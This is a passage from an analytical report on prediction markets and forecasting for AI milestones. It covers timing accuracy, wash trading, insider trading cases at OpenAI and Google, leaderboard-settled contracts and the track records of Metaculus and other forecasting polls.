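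Fan and colleagues repeated this for 282 ladders on every day with enough trading, giving 12,573 combinations of ladder and day. They compared the prices with two simple forecasts. To measure information about whether an event would happen, they used the base rate, meaning how often events with a similarly distant final deadline had happened. To measure information about timing, they kept the market's overall probability but spread it evenly over the remaining days. Prices beat the base rate by 0.25 bits (units of log score to base 2) and the evenly spread forecast by 0.04 bits, so about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

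Even this small amount is uncertain, because the ladders come from only 45 separate conflicts and disputes, and the 95% interval for the improvement on the evenly spread forecast includes zero. Prices had a clearer advantage over a forecast based on how quickly such events usually happen. Nearly all the timing information came from days when traders already thought the event more likely than not. When they thought it less than 20% likely, the market's dates were worse than the evenly spread ones.

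The study also checked prices against 208 unscheduled events that did happen. One day before the first public report, the most traded contract stood at 50 cents or more for 56% of them. For 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions, the figure was 100%. Among the unscheduled events, prices were higher for those that the parties prepared in the open. The median was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but 32 cents for military strikes and the same for ceasefires. Fifty events had a suitable ladder, a set of contracts with successive deadlines, trading the day before. For 42 of them, the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more, read as the expected date, was a median of 18 days too late. For the other eight, no deadline reached 50 cents.

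Overall accuracy can mislead when most markets resolve the same way. In March 2025, Polymarket reported that 90.4% of the time, its prices were on the right side of 50% a month before resolution. But 74% of its Yes/No markets resolve No, so always predicting No would be right about three times in four.

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on timing, because many people who disagree about the date agree that it will probably come at some point. Kalshi's ladder on an OpenAI announcement gave a 44% price for before 2030. Spreading that probability evenly, as Fan and colleagues did, starting in mid-April 2026, gives 10.5% before 2027 and 23% before 2028. Traders' actual prices, 15% and 26%, were only about three to five points higher, and the long-horizon problem or a taste for longshots could account for the gap. So the ladder may contain almost no information about dates beyond what the 44% price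 already implies. That price, the ladder's highest, was also below 50%, the range in which the geopolitical ladders gave little information about timing.

How far this applies to AI is uncertain, because the geopolitical ladders covered weeks or months and AGI contracts cover years. Contracts on model launches may do better, since partners, testers and customers can know about a launch in advance, as diplomats can know about a meeting. An announcement of AGI would depend on a decision inside one company.

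Missing information is enough to explain why the markets predicted dates poorly, since few outsiders can know when a government will order a strike. There were also false alarms, which fit herding more easily. A contract on a strike on Iran by 31 January reached 78 cents in mid-January, but no strike came by the deadline. Of 180 contracts whose deadlines passed in the 90 days before the event, 35 had closed at 50 cents or more on at least one day. Fan and colleagues do not try to establish why, and traders who independently misread the same threats would have produced the same record.

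Gains and losses from bets on when events would happen nevertheless added up to $836 million, more than the $662 million from bets on whether they would happen. Only 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts active in at least five ladders appeared to have real skill at timing. Adding the recent trades of those accounts, or of any other group, to current prices did not improve predictions of whether an event was days away. Most of the money bet on dates therefore changed hands without making prices more informative.

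Readers can still learn more from a ladder of contracts with different expiry dates than from one contract. The price of a contract that expires more than a week from now includes the chance that the event happens after the coming week, so it overstates the chance that the event happens within the week. When such a contract was priced at 50% or more, the event followed within seven days 24% of the time. Warnings based on the whole ladder were right 45% of the time, though they preceded fewer of the events.

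### Volume, attention and wash trades

More trading ought to make a price more reliable if each trader adds independent evidence. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on the 1,000 highest-volume Polymarket contracts, on all subjects. The paper scored contracts by how much attention they drew and by how close their prices seven days before resolution were to the outcome. Of the 679 contracts it could score, 515 were within 25 cents of the outcome, and these had 68.2% of the volume. Another 19 contracts drew heavy attention but were more than 25 cents off. They had 22.1% of the volume, most of it on the 2024 US presidential election. The paper concludes that Polymarket is mainly an information market and only partly an attention market.

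The score can't support such a general conclusion. A contract at 60 cents can never come within 25 cents of the outcome, even if 60% was exactly the right forecast. The score therefore separates questions that were nearly settled a week ahead from those still open, and gives little evidence of whether traders had pooled knowledge. A heavily traded contract at 98 cents may only reflect what everyone had read in the news. The 679 contracts also averaged nearly $12 million in volume, about six times as much as the Polymarket contract on Anthropic leading in June 2026.

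Other records suggest that trading volume alone is a poor guide to forecast quality. Fan and colleagues found no sign that geopolitical contracts with more trading gave earlier warning. Nechepurenko cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 US elections, in which 93% of markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest platform. PredictIt is a small real-money site that limited traders to $850, but the platforms differed in many other ways, so the limit may not explain the gap. Nechepurenko also cites a study by Sethi and colleagues, which found that traders who believed prediction-market forecasts would have made more profitable bets than those who believed statistical models based on polls.

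Some of the volume is wash trading, which people can do with partners or between their own accounts. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, counted only trades in which an account traded with itself or immediately reversed a trade with the same partner. By this strict test, the median share across 600 Polymarket markets was 0.97%, though one market reached 22.2%.

Fan and colleagues used a broader method devised by Sirolly and colleagues. It scores each account by how often it ends up with no position, then raises or lowers that score according to the scores of the accounts it trades with. This helps identify groups that pass shares among themselves. The method flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the geopolitical markets they studied. Sirolly and colleagues had classified nearly 25% of Polymarket's historical volume as wash trading.

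Wash trades are noise rather than herding, because the people making them aren't following anyone. But they could start herding if other traders mistake them for real interest. They also make a contract's volume a less reliable measure of how many opinions its price combines. None of these estimates covers AI contracts separately.

### Large accounts and runs of one-sided trading

A small number of accounts do most of the trading. Qin and Yang separate makers, who post offers and wait, from takers, who accept them. Across all subjects, the top 1% of maker accounts handled 84.1% of the makers' volume, and the top 1% of taker accounts handled 69.7% of the takers' volume. One person can use several accounts, so the true concentration is probably higher. Fan and colleagues cite a study by Akey and colleagues in which the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits.

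Less popular contracts depend on fewer people. Mancino and colleagues calculated how concentrated trading was in each market. In the contracts that drew heavy attention, it was about as concentrated as if 75 accounts had traded equal amounts. In the others, the equivalent number was between 10 and 23, even though all of these contracts were among Polymarket's 1,000 largest.

Concentrated trading may make prices more accurate, and it is not the same as herding or noise. Fan and colleagues cite work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that attributes the accuracy of Polymarket's prices to a skilled minority of traders. But when trading is concentrated, a price can't be read as the view of thousands of people just because thousands of accounts have traded.

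The clearest signs of possible copying are in the order of trades. Qin and Yang found that when a contract cost between 20 and 80 cents, purchases tended to follow purchases and sales tended to follow sales. Cascades would produce such runs, but so would a large order filled by several sellers, which appears in the records as several purchases, or market makers who are slow to raise their prices and so attract buyer after buyer. Markets with more one-sided trading also had worse Brier scores. If that trading had come from people with good information, forecasts should have been better. But uncertain questions may attract more one-sided trading, and they have worse Brier scores anyway.

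Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found evidence that fits copying more closely. They tracked shares bought below 10 cents by people who had posted an offer and waited for a seller. These shares traded 4.9% higher after five minutes, 7.0% higher after an hour and 6.6% higher after a day, but the same purchases had lost 36.3% by the time the contracts resolved. Buyers who follow one another, or who hope to resell to somebody more enthusiastic, would produce this pattern. Part of the early gain probably isn't real, because these buyers paid the lower price in the order book while some later buyers paid the higher one. The calculation also leaves out shares that nobody traded again within the period measured. It combines markets on all subjects, so it doesn't show whether cheap AI contracts follow the same pattern.

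### When newspapers quote the odds

Press coverage could also push a rising price higher, if newspapers report the rise and their readers then buy. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, examined the link from prices to news coverage. They matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025, on all subjects, with 6,990 English-language news articles. They found 44,976 occasions when a price moved by at least five points during a burst of one-sided trading.

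In the three days after such a price move, news articles cited the contract's odds about 33% more often than in comparable weeks without one. A news event could have caused both the move and the coverage, so this doesn't show that journalists were responding to the price. A contract's existing prominence predicted citation much better than the size of the move did. Only about 1.4% of the moves were followed by a citation within a week.

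A contract's prominence also determines how exposed the public is to a distorted price. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated how much money accompanied a five-point price move. The median was about $22,000 for contracts where they could measure an effect, and about $8,100 for technology contracts. These figures measure the money that traded, not what a manipulator would lose. The contracts that took little money to move were rarely cited. Dividing the money accompanying a move by the chance of a citation gave between $0.7 million and $1 million for both obscure and prominent contracts.

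Nechepurenko uses the aftermath of the June 2024 presidential debate to show how published odds can become a focal point. Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw from the election rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day. Donors and party officials could then react to the odds as well as to the debate. Nechepurenko adds that Polymarket's election market had its greatest influence that summer, when small orders still moved prices a lot, and that it became harder to move only closer to the vote. The argument is conceptual, and Nechepurenko acknowledges that nobody has isolated the effect of the odds from that of polls, news and the debate.

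Neither work measures whether coverage leads to further trading, so a full feedback loop remains unproven. For technology, the link from price moves to coverage is also doubtful, since citations rose after price moves in 2024 but not in 2025. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that reporters cover product announcements directly and have little need for the odds. If that holds for AI, headlines probably move prices more often than the reverse. Traders would still be responding to the same few stories, but newspapers would not be amplifying the resulting price moves.

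## People with inside knowledge or control of the outcome

Most people who bet on AI learn from the same public announcements. Staff at an AI lab may have the news days or months earlier, so their trades can add information to a price, which outsiders copying one another cannot do. Lab managers have a further advantage because they decide many of the events the contracts cover.

### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

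In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, including the real-money exchange Polymarket. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report at length, OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bets concerned a product launch or moved a price.

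Wired also cited an analysis of Polymarket's public ledger by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (blockchain accounts) as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The criteria included the age of the account, its trading history and the size of the bet. Some of the bets were on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and others were on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. Two days after Altman's removal in November 2023, a new wallet bet on his return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

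In the most striking cluster, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

The ledger doesn't show who owns the wallets. The 13 could belong to 13 employees, to one person, or to outsiders who had heard a rumor, and no public evidence connects any of them to the dismissed employee. The pattern would be much weaker evidence if many other new wallets had bet on the wrong dates. A profit shows that a trader bought at a good price, but not how much the purchase improved the forecast.

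Smaller winnings raised similar suspicions in December 2025. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

### The statement that Manifold traders saw coming

A case on Manifold, the play-money site, shows more clearly how insiders affect a price. On 20 May 2023 a user who knew that a public statement on AI risk was being prepared opened three markets on whether another well-known statement would appear by the end of May, June or July. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the statement on 30 May. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and its signatories included the heads of the leading laboratories.

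The May market opened at 50%, and traders who had no evidence soon pushed it down to 10%. Several people who had seen the statement or heard about it then bought Yes, and the price climbed back to around 50%. Some of them agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply without revealing that they had inside knowledge. They also filled the comments with jokes, and some users concluded that people were buying only for fun. The last jump, from 59% to 92%, came after the statement had gone online but 24 minutes before the Center announced it on Twitter. The buyer had signed the statement and stayed up refreshing the web page.

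A 10% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.81. The 55% forecast scored 0.20, but people who knew the release date could have brought the score close to zero. Inside knowledge can reach the price late under Ostrovsky's theorem, which guarantees only that the price will be right by the close.

Outsiders learned more about whether a statement was coming than about when. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading, and put the chance of a statement by the end of June or July at 90% or more. But the forecaster put the chance of one by the end of May at only 55%, bet against it, and lost. Polymarket's geopolitical ladders were also weak on timing.

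The Center asked the market's creator to delete it, because a leak could have come before the Center's press material was ready. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets for such reasons and left it up, though its team later apologized for the stress. The public got a hint of the news about a week before it would have learned it anyway.

### The case against a Google engineer

The criminal case closest to AI milestones concerns bets on search rankings. On 27 May 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he used confidential data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on "Year in Search", Google's annual list of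 top trending searches. He allegedly backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when the internal data changed.

Gizmodo reported that the account, called AlphaRaccoon, also won over $150,000 in November 2025 by picking the launch day of Google's Gemini 3.0 model. The odds were less lopsided than on some of the search bets, and a careful outsider could have won this one.

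Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Kalshi's regulator, filed a parallel civil suit. The law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) explains why the two fraud charges face different obstacles. Wire fraud requires that the information be the company's property. In July 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction of a former OpenSea executive who had bought digital collectibles before the marketplace featured them. The court held that confidential information counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the business. Prosecutors in Spagnuolo's case therefore describe at length how much Google's advertising business gains from keeping the list secret.

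The commodities charge doesn't require property, but it does require a Polymarket contract to be a "swap", a type of financial derivative. Sidley thinks this may be harder to argue for search rankings, which mainly affect Google's own revenue, than for the fall of a head of state, which can move oil prices. A major AI model release can move the shares of several companies, so prosecutors would probably find both the property and swap arguments easier to make in a case about a launch.

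In the latest reported step, Spagnuolo's lawyers filed a motion to dismiss on 2 September 2026. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and that the data had no commercial value to Google. They also argue that the United States has no authority over an Italian citizen in Zurich using a platform that is run by a Panama-based entity and closed to Americans. Lawyers writing in Law360 consider the case harder for the government than an earlier one over foreign trades, in which a US bank had to pay out $20 million.

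A soldier accused of betting on the removal of Venezuela's president will probably be the first person tried in the US for insider trading on a prediction market. A judge set the trial for December 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge sets trial date for soldier accused of profiting $400,000*.

Kalshi's own rules bar people from trading a contract if they have material non-public information about it, work for the organization whose data settle it, or can influence the outcome. In early 2026 it suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 of trades, according to Fortune (2026). Polymarket used to be more permissive. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, telling an interviewer that people "having an edge to the market is a good thing". Polymarket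 has since rewritten its rules to forbid trading on confidential information, according to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Enforcement is harder there than on Kalshi because traders on Polymarket's main platform use pseudonymous wallets.

### What insiders add and what they cost

Supporters of insider trading argue that prediction markets exist to reveal information and that insiders have the best information. A newspaper reader who sees a launch contract jump from 20% to 90% learns something true without losing any money.

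How useful insiders' information is depends on how early it arrives. A forecast that becomes accurate 40 hours before a browser launch helps very few people make a decision. A month's warning could help a customer who is about to sign a contract with a rival. But trading early gives others more time to identify the insiders, and the Manifold group hid what it knew for as long as it could.

Outsiders pay for the insiders' profits. Suppose a launch this week has a 50% chance. If 10% of orders come from people who know the answer and the rest are random, a purchase of Yes implies a 55% chance of a launch. To avoid losing money, a market maker must then charge at least 55 cents for Yes and pay at most 45. If insiders place 30% of the orders, those prices become 65 and 35. An outsider whose own research supports a 60% chance would buy at 55 cents but not at 65, so at the higher price that research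 doesn't affect the price. Near the launch, losing outsiders' research hardly matters because the insiders know more anyway. Earlier, when insiders know little, market makers' fear of them can still keep the prices far apart.

It is less clear whether this drives many people away in practice. Struct recorded 3,568 traders and $6 million of volume on a Polymarket contract about the release of Gemini 3.0, even though any trader could have guessed that some Google staff knew the date.

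Outsiders can also copy suspected insiders instead of leaving the market. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes AI bots on Polymarket that look for signs of insider trading and alert people to bet in the same markets. Copying a suspect makes sense if that person knows something, but dozens of trades may then reflect one person's information, or none if the suspicion is wrong. Somebody could also pose as an insider by opening several new wallets and buying heavily shortly before a rumored launch, then sell to the people who copy the trades.

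An employer can object to insider betting even when it makes the price more accurate, because an employee who signed a confidentiality agreement breaks it by betting on inside information. A company that expects leaks may also tell fewer employees, which leaves less information for anyone to trade on. Companies could restrict even information they now share widely. Google, for example, said that the tool Spagnuolo used was available to all its employees.

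### How far ahead an insider can see

An insider may know next month's launch date, but hardly anyone can know the year AGI will arrive. Kalshi's real-money contracts on an OpenAI announcement of AGI illustrate why this matters. Suppose that in April 2026 someone at OpenAI knew for certain that the company would not announce AGI that year, and suppose this knowledge revealed nothing about later years.

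| Announcement before | Price, April 2026 | Chance given the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 0% |
| 2028 | 26% | 13% |
| 2030 | 44% | 34% |

The secret reveals how the shortest contract will resolve and lowers the estimated probability for the longest by ten points. Trading on it would also be less profitable on the longest contract because the return could take longer. Before fees and interest, a No share bought at 85 cents on the 2027 deadline returns 18% by the end of the year. A No share on the 2030 deadline costs 56 cents and, given the secret, is worth 66 cents. Its expected return is the same, but the trader might wait nearly four years for it. Kalshi bars OpenAI's staff from trading on this.

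Staff also know how research is going, which can matter over a longer period. Someone who has just seen a promising method fail would have reason to lower their estimates for each of the next several years. But they would know only about their own laboratory, and others might have made the same idea work. Inside trading is therefore a good explanation for sharp, accurate moves in launch contracts, but it gives little reason to trust the price of a contract that settles in 2030.

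### When the laboratory decides the outcome

Kalshi also lists contracts on whether a company will release a named model before a given date. A release to only some paying subscribers counts, but a closed test does not. A manager can therefore decide the outcome by opening the model to a few subscribers the day before the deadline or by waiting one more day, even though the model's abilities may be the same in both cases. A finished model may also have to wait for computing power, safety tests or a marketing date, so a release contract is a forecast of a business decision as well as of technical progress.

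Some contracts give laboratories still more discretion. One pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. On a literal reading, a company could settle it by stopping one small project and giving safety as the reason. Another contract, on the first device OpenAI makes with the designer Jony Ive, lists OpenAI and Altman among the sources that determine the result.

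Kalshi reviews any trader's position above $25,000 in the release and pause contracts. That sum is too small to influence a laboratory's strategy, but enough to tempt an employee who can delay a launch by a day. Companies have more to gain from publicity than from the bet, and the manipulation experiments suggest that moving a thinly traded price would be cheap.

Control matters most in markets on AGI, because OpenAI decides what to call AGI. Traders could agree on the 44% price for an announcement before 2030 and still disagree widely about the technology. One might think OpenAI has an 80% chance of building AGI by then and, if it does, a 55% chance of announcing it in time. Another might put the chance of building it at only 30%, but be certain that OpenAI would announce it if it did and see a 20% chance of an announcement if it didn't.

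### Contracts that settle on a leaderboard

Monthly contracts on the best AI model settle on Arena's rankings, so users' votes decide them rather than any single laboratory, but a company can still release a new model before the month ends. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) describes how Polymarket's and Kalshi's rules treat such a release. Polymarket's contracts cover any eligible model from a company, while each of Kalshi's covers one named model. In October 2026, Polymarket paid out on Google, but every model Kalshi had listed lost. All of Kalshi's listed models also lost in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket.

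The exchanges also check the leaderboard two hours apart and break ties differently. If the scores are still tied, Polymarket picks the company that comes first alphabetically, so Anthropic would beat Google.

The best-documented disputes concern the leaderboard rather than any particular payout. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed users Google's and OpenAI's models most often, which gave those companies more data. They also found that 205 of 243 models had disappeared from the site without explanation. Arena's operators, then called LMArena, rejected the conclusions.

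People can also fake votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* shows, using an offline simulation, that about a thousand votes could shift the rankings if the site had no bot defenses. An anonymous Reddit user claimed to have done something similar on the real site while betting on the rankings, and readers of the post estimated the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. The operators replied that their defenses filter out such votes. Nobody has independently established whether the attack worked.

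The money at stake is much larger than that. The Polymarket contract for December 2025 alone drew $36 million in volume. A later correction might not help the losers. *TOPAI*, Kalshi's rules for an early contract on which company would top the leaderboard, excluded any revision made after the contract expired. If the operators had found and removed fake votes the day after expiration, the original winners would have kept their money.

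## How forecasts on AI questions have turned out

Insider trades, faked votes and awkward rules can all distort a price, but the direct way to judge forecasts is to compare them with what happened. For AI, most of the evidence comes from forecasting polls, and few real-money contracts have an earlier price on record to compare with the result.

### Metaculus up to 2023

In 2023 Metaculus scored every AI question that had resolved on its site. The 64 yes/no questions had received 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and the 88 questions with a numerical answer had received 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. On the yes/no questions, the community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Critics had earlier scored a smaller set of these questions, got 0.237, and described the forecasts as near chance.

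The Metaculus community's score of 0.207 on 64 questions is not evidence of poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score that badly. When such a forecaster says 70%, the event happens seven times in ten, for a score of 0.09, and fails to happen three times in ten, for a score of 0.49. The average is 0.21, and nobody can improve on it without more information. Metaculus simulated its 64 questions many times, assuming in each run that the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the community still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. However, 64 questions are also too few to establish good calibration.

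For the numerical questions, Metaculus used a variant of the Brier score. A forecast that spreads probability over a range of answers implies a probability that the answer will be below 10, another that it will be below 11, and so on. Metaculus averaged the Brier scores of these probabilities. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the whole range.

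Metaculus calculates a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result away from the middle, a step known as extremizing. Extremizing helps when people hold separate evidence, like the two traders whose independent 70% estimates combine to 84%, but not when they have all read the same article. The Metaculus Prediction did better than the community on yes/no questions (0.182 against 0.207) and slightly worse on numerical ones (0.103 against 0.096). According to Metaculus, the community was already overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, and extremizing added to that overconfidence. These scores also reflect the weighting by past record, so they don't isolate the effect of extremizing.

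An earlier set of questions showed the same overconfidence more clearly. By mid-2021, 16 numerical questions bearing on the speed or safety of AI progress had resolved. Only two answers fell within the middle 50% of the forecast distribution, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 500. Eight answers showed faster or less safe progress than forecast and eight showed the opposite, so the forecasts were not biased in one direction. On yes/no questions about whether some development would occur by a set date, forecasters tended to expect too many developments. The median forecasts implied that about 17 of 41 would resolve Yes, and 11 did.

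Prize money did not obviously make forecasts on AI questions more accurate. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, and by June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved clearly. Metaculus scored these with a version of the log score in which zero is no better than spreading probability evenly. The forecasts averaged 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus and makes the comparison somewhat unfair. Within the tournament, however, forecasts made further ahead did not score worse.

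Accuracy in the tournament did not rise with the number of forecasters. A cascade would produce this result, but it is only weak evidence of copying. The crowds ranged from about 25 to 100 people, and each forecaster after the first 25 would add little accuracy even if nobody copied.

Forecasters in the tournament underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors canceled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall. The computing questions may have little to do with AI, because several concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

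### Forecasts of the fast years

Most of those questions had closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release. Two later exercises cover the period since, and forecasters again underestimated progress on several benchmarks in both.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a poll in which participants also tried to change one another's minds. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions with known outcomes, and gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

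| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four surprises in the same direction are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent ones would be, because all four depend on how fast language models improved after 2022. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss all four.

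The experts may have done better than the superforecasters on AI because they expected faster progress, which is what happened, rather than because they knew more. They also expected faster progress on climate technology, where they were less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

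The tournament supports pooling, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Individuals did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended existing trends. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule but not the trend rule. On questions like these, the combined forecast of well-qualified people may therefore add little to what a reader could get by extending past trends.

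A survey by AI Digest, a site that publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year. The 421 respondents were mostly readers who had come across it on X or in the site's newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Figure when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
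|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
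| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. The RE-Bench forecast was nearly as close, but the result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and two other strong models might have scored higher. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a hacking test. Many of the respondents who gave written reasons expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores because the scores might attract scrutiny. This prediction, which was about what companies would report rather than what models could do, was wrong.

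The revenue forecast shows how a crowd can share an error. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and applying that multiple to the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The outdated number therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the miss, and averaging the forecasts could not have removed this error because every respondent saw the same number. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

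Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet the group still underestimated how fast AI companies' sales would grow. They also overestimated public concern about AI, as one might expect from people so focused on the subject.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of these questions resolved, all Yes. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, though three questions are very weak evidence. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025.

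Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster gains on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament likewise found almost no relation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk. Accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to whose AGI date to believe.

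Errors this one-sided could come from forecasters copying each other or relying on the same sources, but they could also come from a few years of unusually fast progress that surprised each forecaster independently. We can't tell which from the polls, because nobody compared people who saw the crowd's forecast with people who didn't.

### The short record of real-money contracts

An analyst needs a contract's price at a fixed time before settlement to score it in the same way. Polymarket's real-money contract on the best AI model of October 2026 is one of the few AI contracts with both a dated price and a known result. Google was at 70% in mid-October and won, which gives a Brier score of 0.09. One win by a favorite is almost no evidence of calibration, since a 70% forecast and a 90% forecast would both have looked right.

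Contracts on the release of GPT-6, the OpenAI model known as Astra, show how prices respond to news. In July, Polymarket's real-money odds of a release by 30 September were about 78%. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was slowing the release because its tests could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. SUN MEDIA's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts the odds in mid-August at 72% for a release by 30 September and 59% for one by 15 September.

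A six-point fall is a small reaction to a warning from the company that controls the date. Traders may already have allowed for a delay. They may also have taken the statement as a sign that the model was nearly finished, because companies seldom describe test results for a model that is a year away. In both cases the price would reflect evidence, but it is also possible that most holders didn't revise their bets. The two mid-August prices implied a 13% chance for the second half of September and a 28% chance for October or later.

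Every contract in that ladder depends on the same release date, so together they add only one result to the record, however many deadlines Polymarket lists. A trader who guessed the date wrongly would probably lose on several of them.

Checking whether market prices match how often events happen takes many results. Even with 84 independent contracts that had each traded at 70 cents, the share that paid out would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. A monthly race for the best model supplies twelve results a year, so it would take seven years to produce 84, even if the favorite always traded at 70 cents. Only a handful of AI contracts have known prices and outcomes, and several of those settled in ways that had little to do with AI's abilities.

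### Olympiad gold

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Polymarket had a real-money contract on whether any AI would win a gold medal at the olympiad by the end of that year. Struct records about $1 million of volume from 929 traders. In the last trades it lists, Yes shares cost 0.1 cents and No shares 99.9 cents.

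The reason is probably in the rules. Their first sentence is about whether any AI "gets a gold medal", but they name two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, which are separate contests for AI systems. The contract would pay if either source showed by the deadline that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The rules did not list the olympiad's organizers or the companies' announcements as sources. The final price of 0.1 cents implies that traders were almost certain neither contest would declare a winner in time.

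Someone who correctly foresaw the July result, bought Yes and held on ended up with shares worth a tenth of a cent each. A reader who took the closing price as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have concluded the opposite of the truth. The price may still have been an excellent forecast of how the contract would settle. By the end, traders were pooling their readings of two sentences in the rules rather than their views on the mathematics.

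A similar problem arose before there were real-money markets on AI, when a system met the technical target of an early Metaculus question but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. Olympiad contracts attracted less money after 2025. In June, the contract on the 2026 olympiad was at 82 cents and had drawn about a tenth as many traders as its predecessor. Traders had to predict how the contract would be settled as well as how the models would perform.

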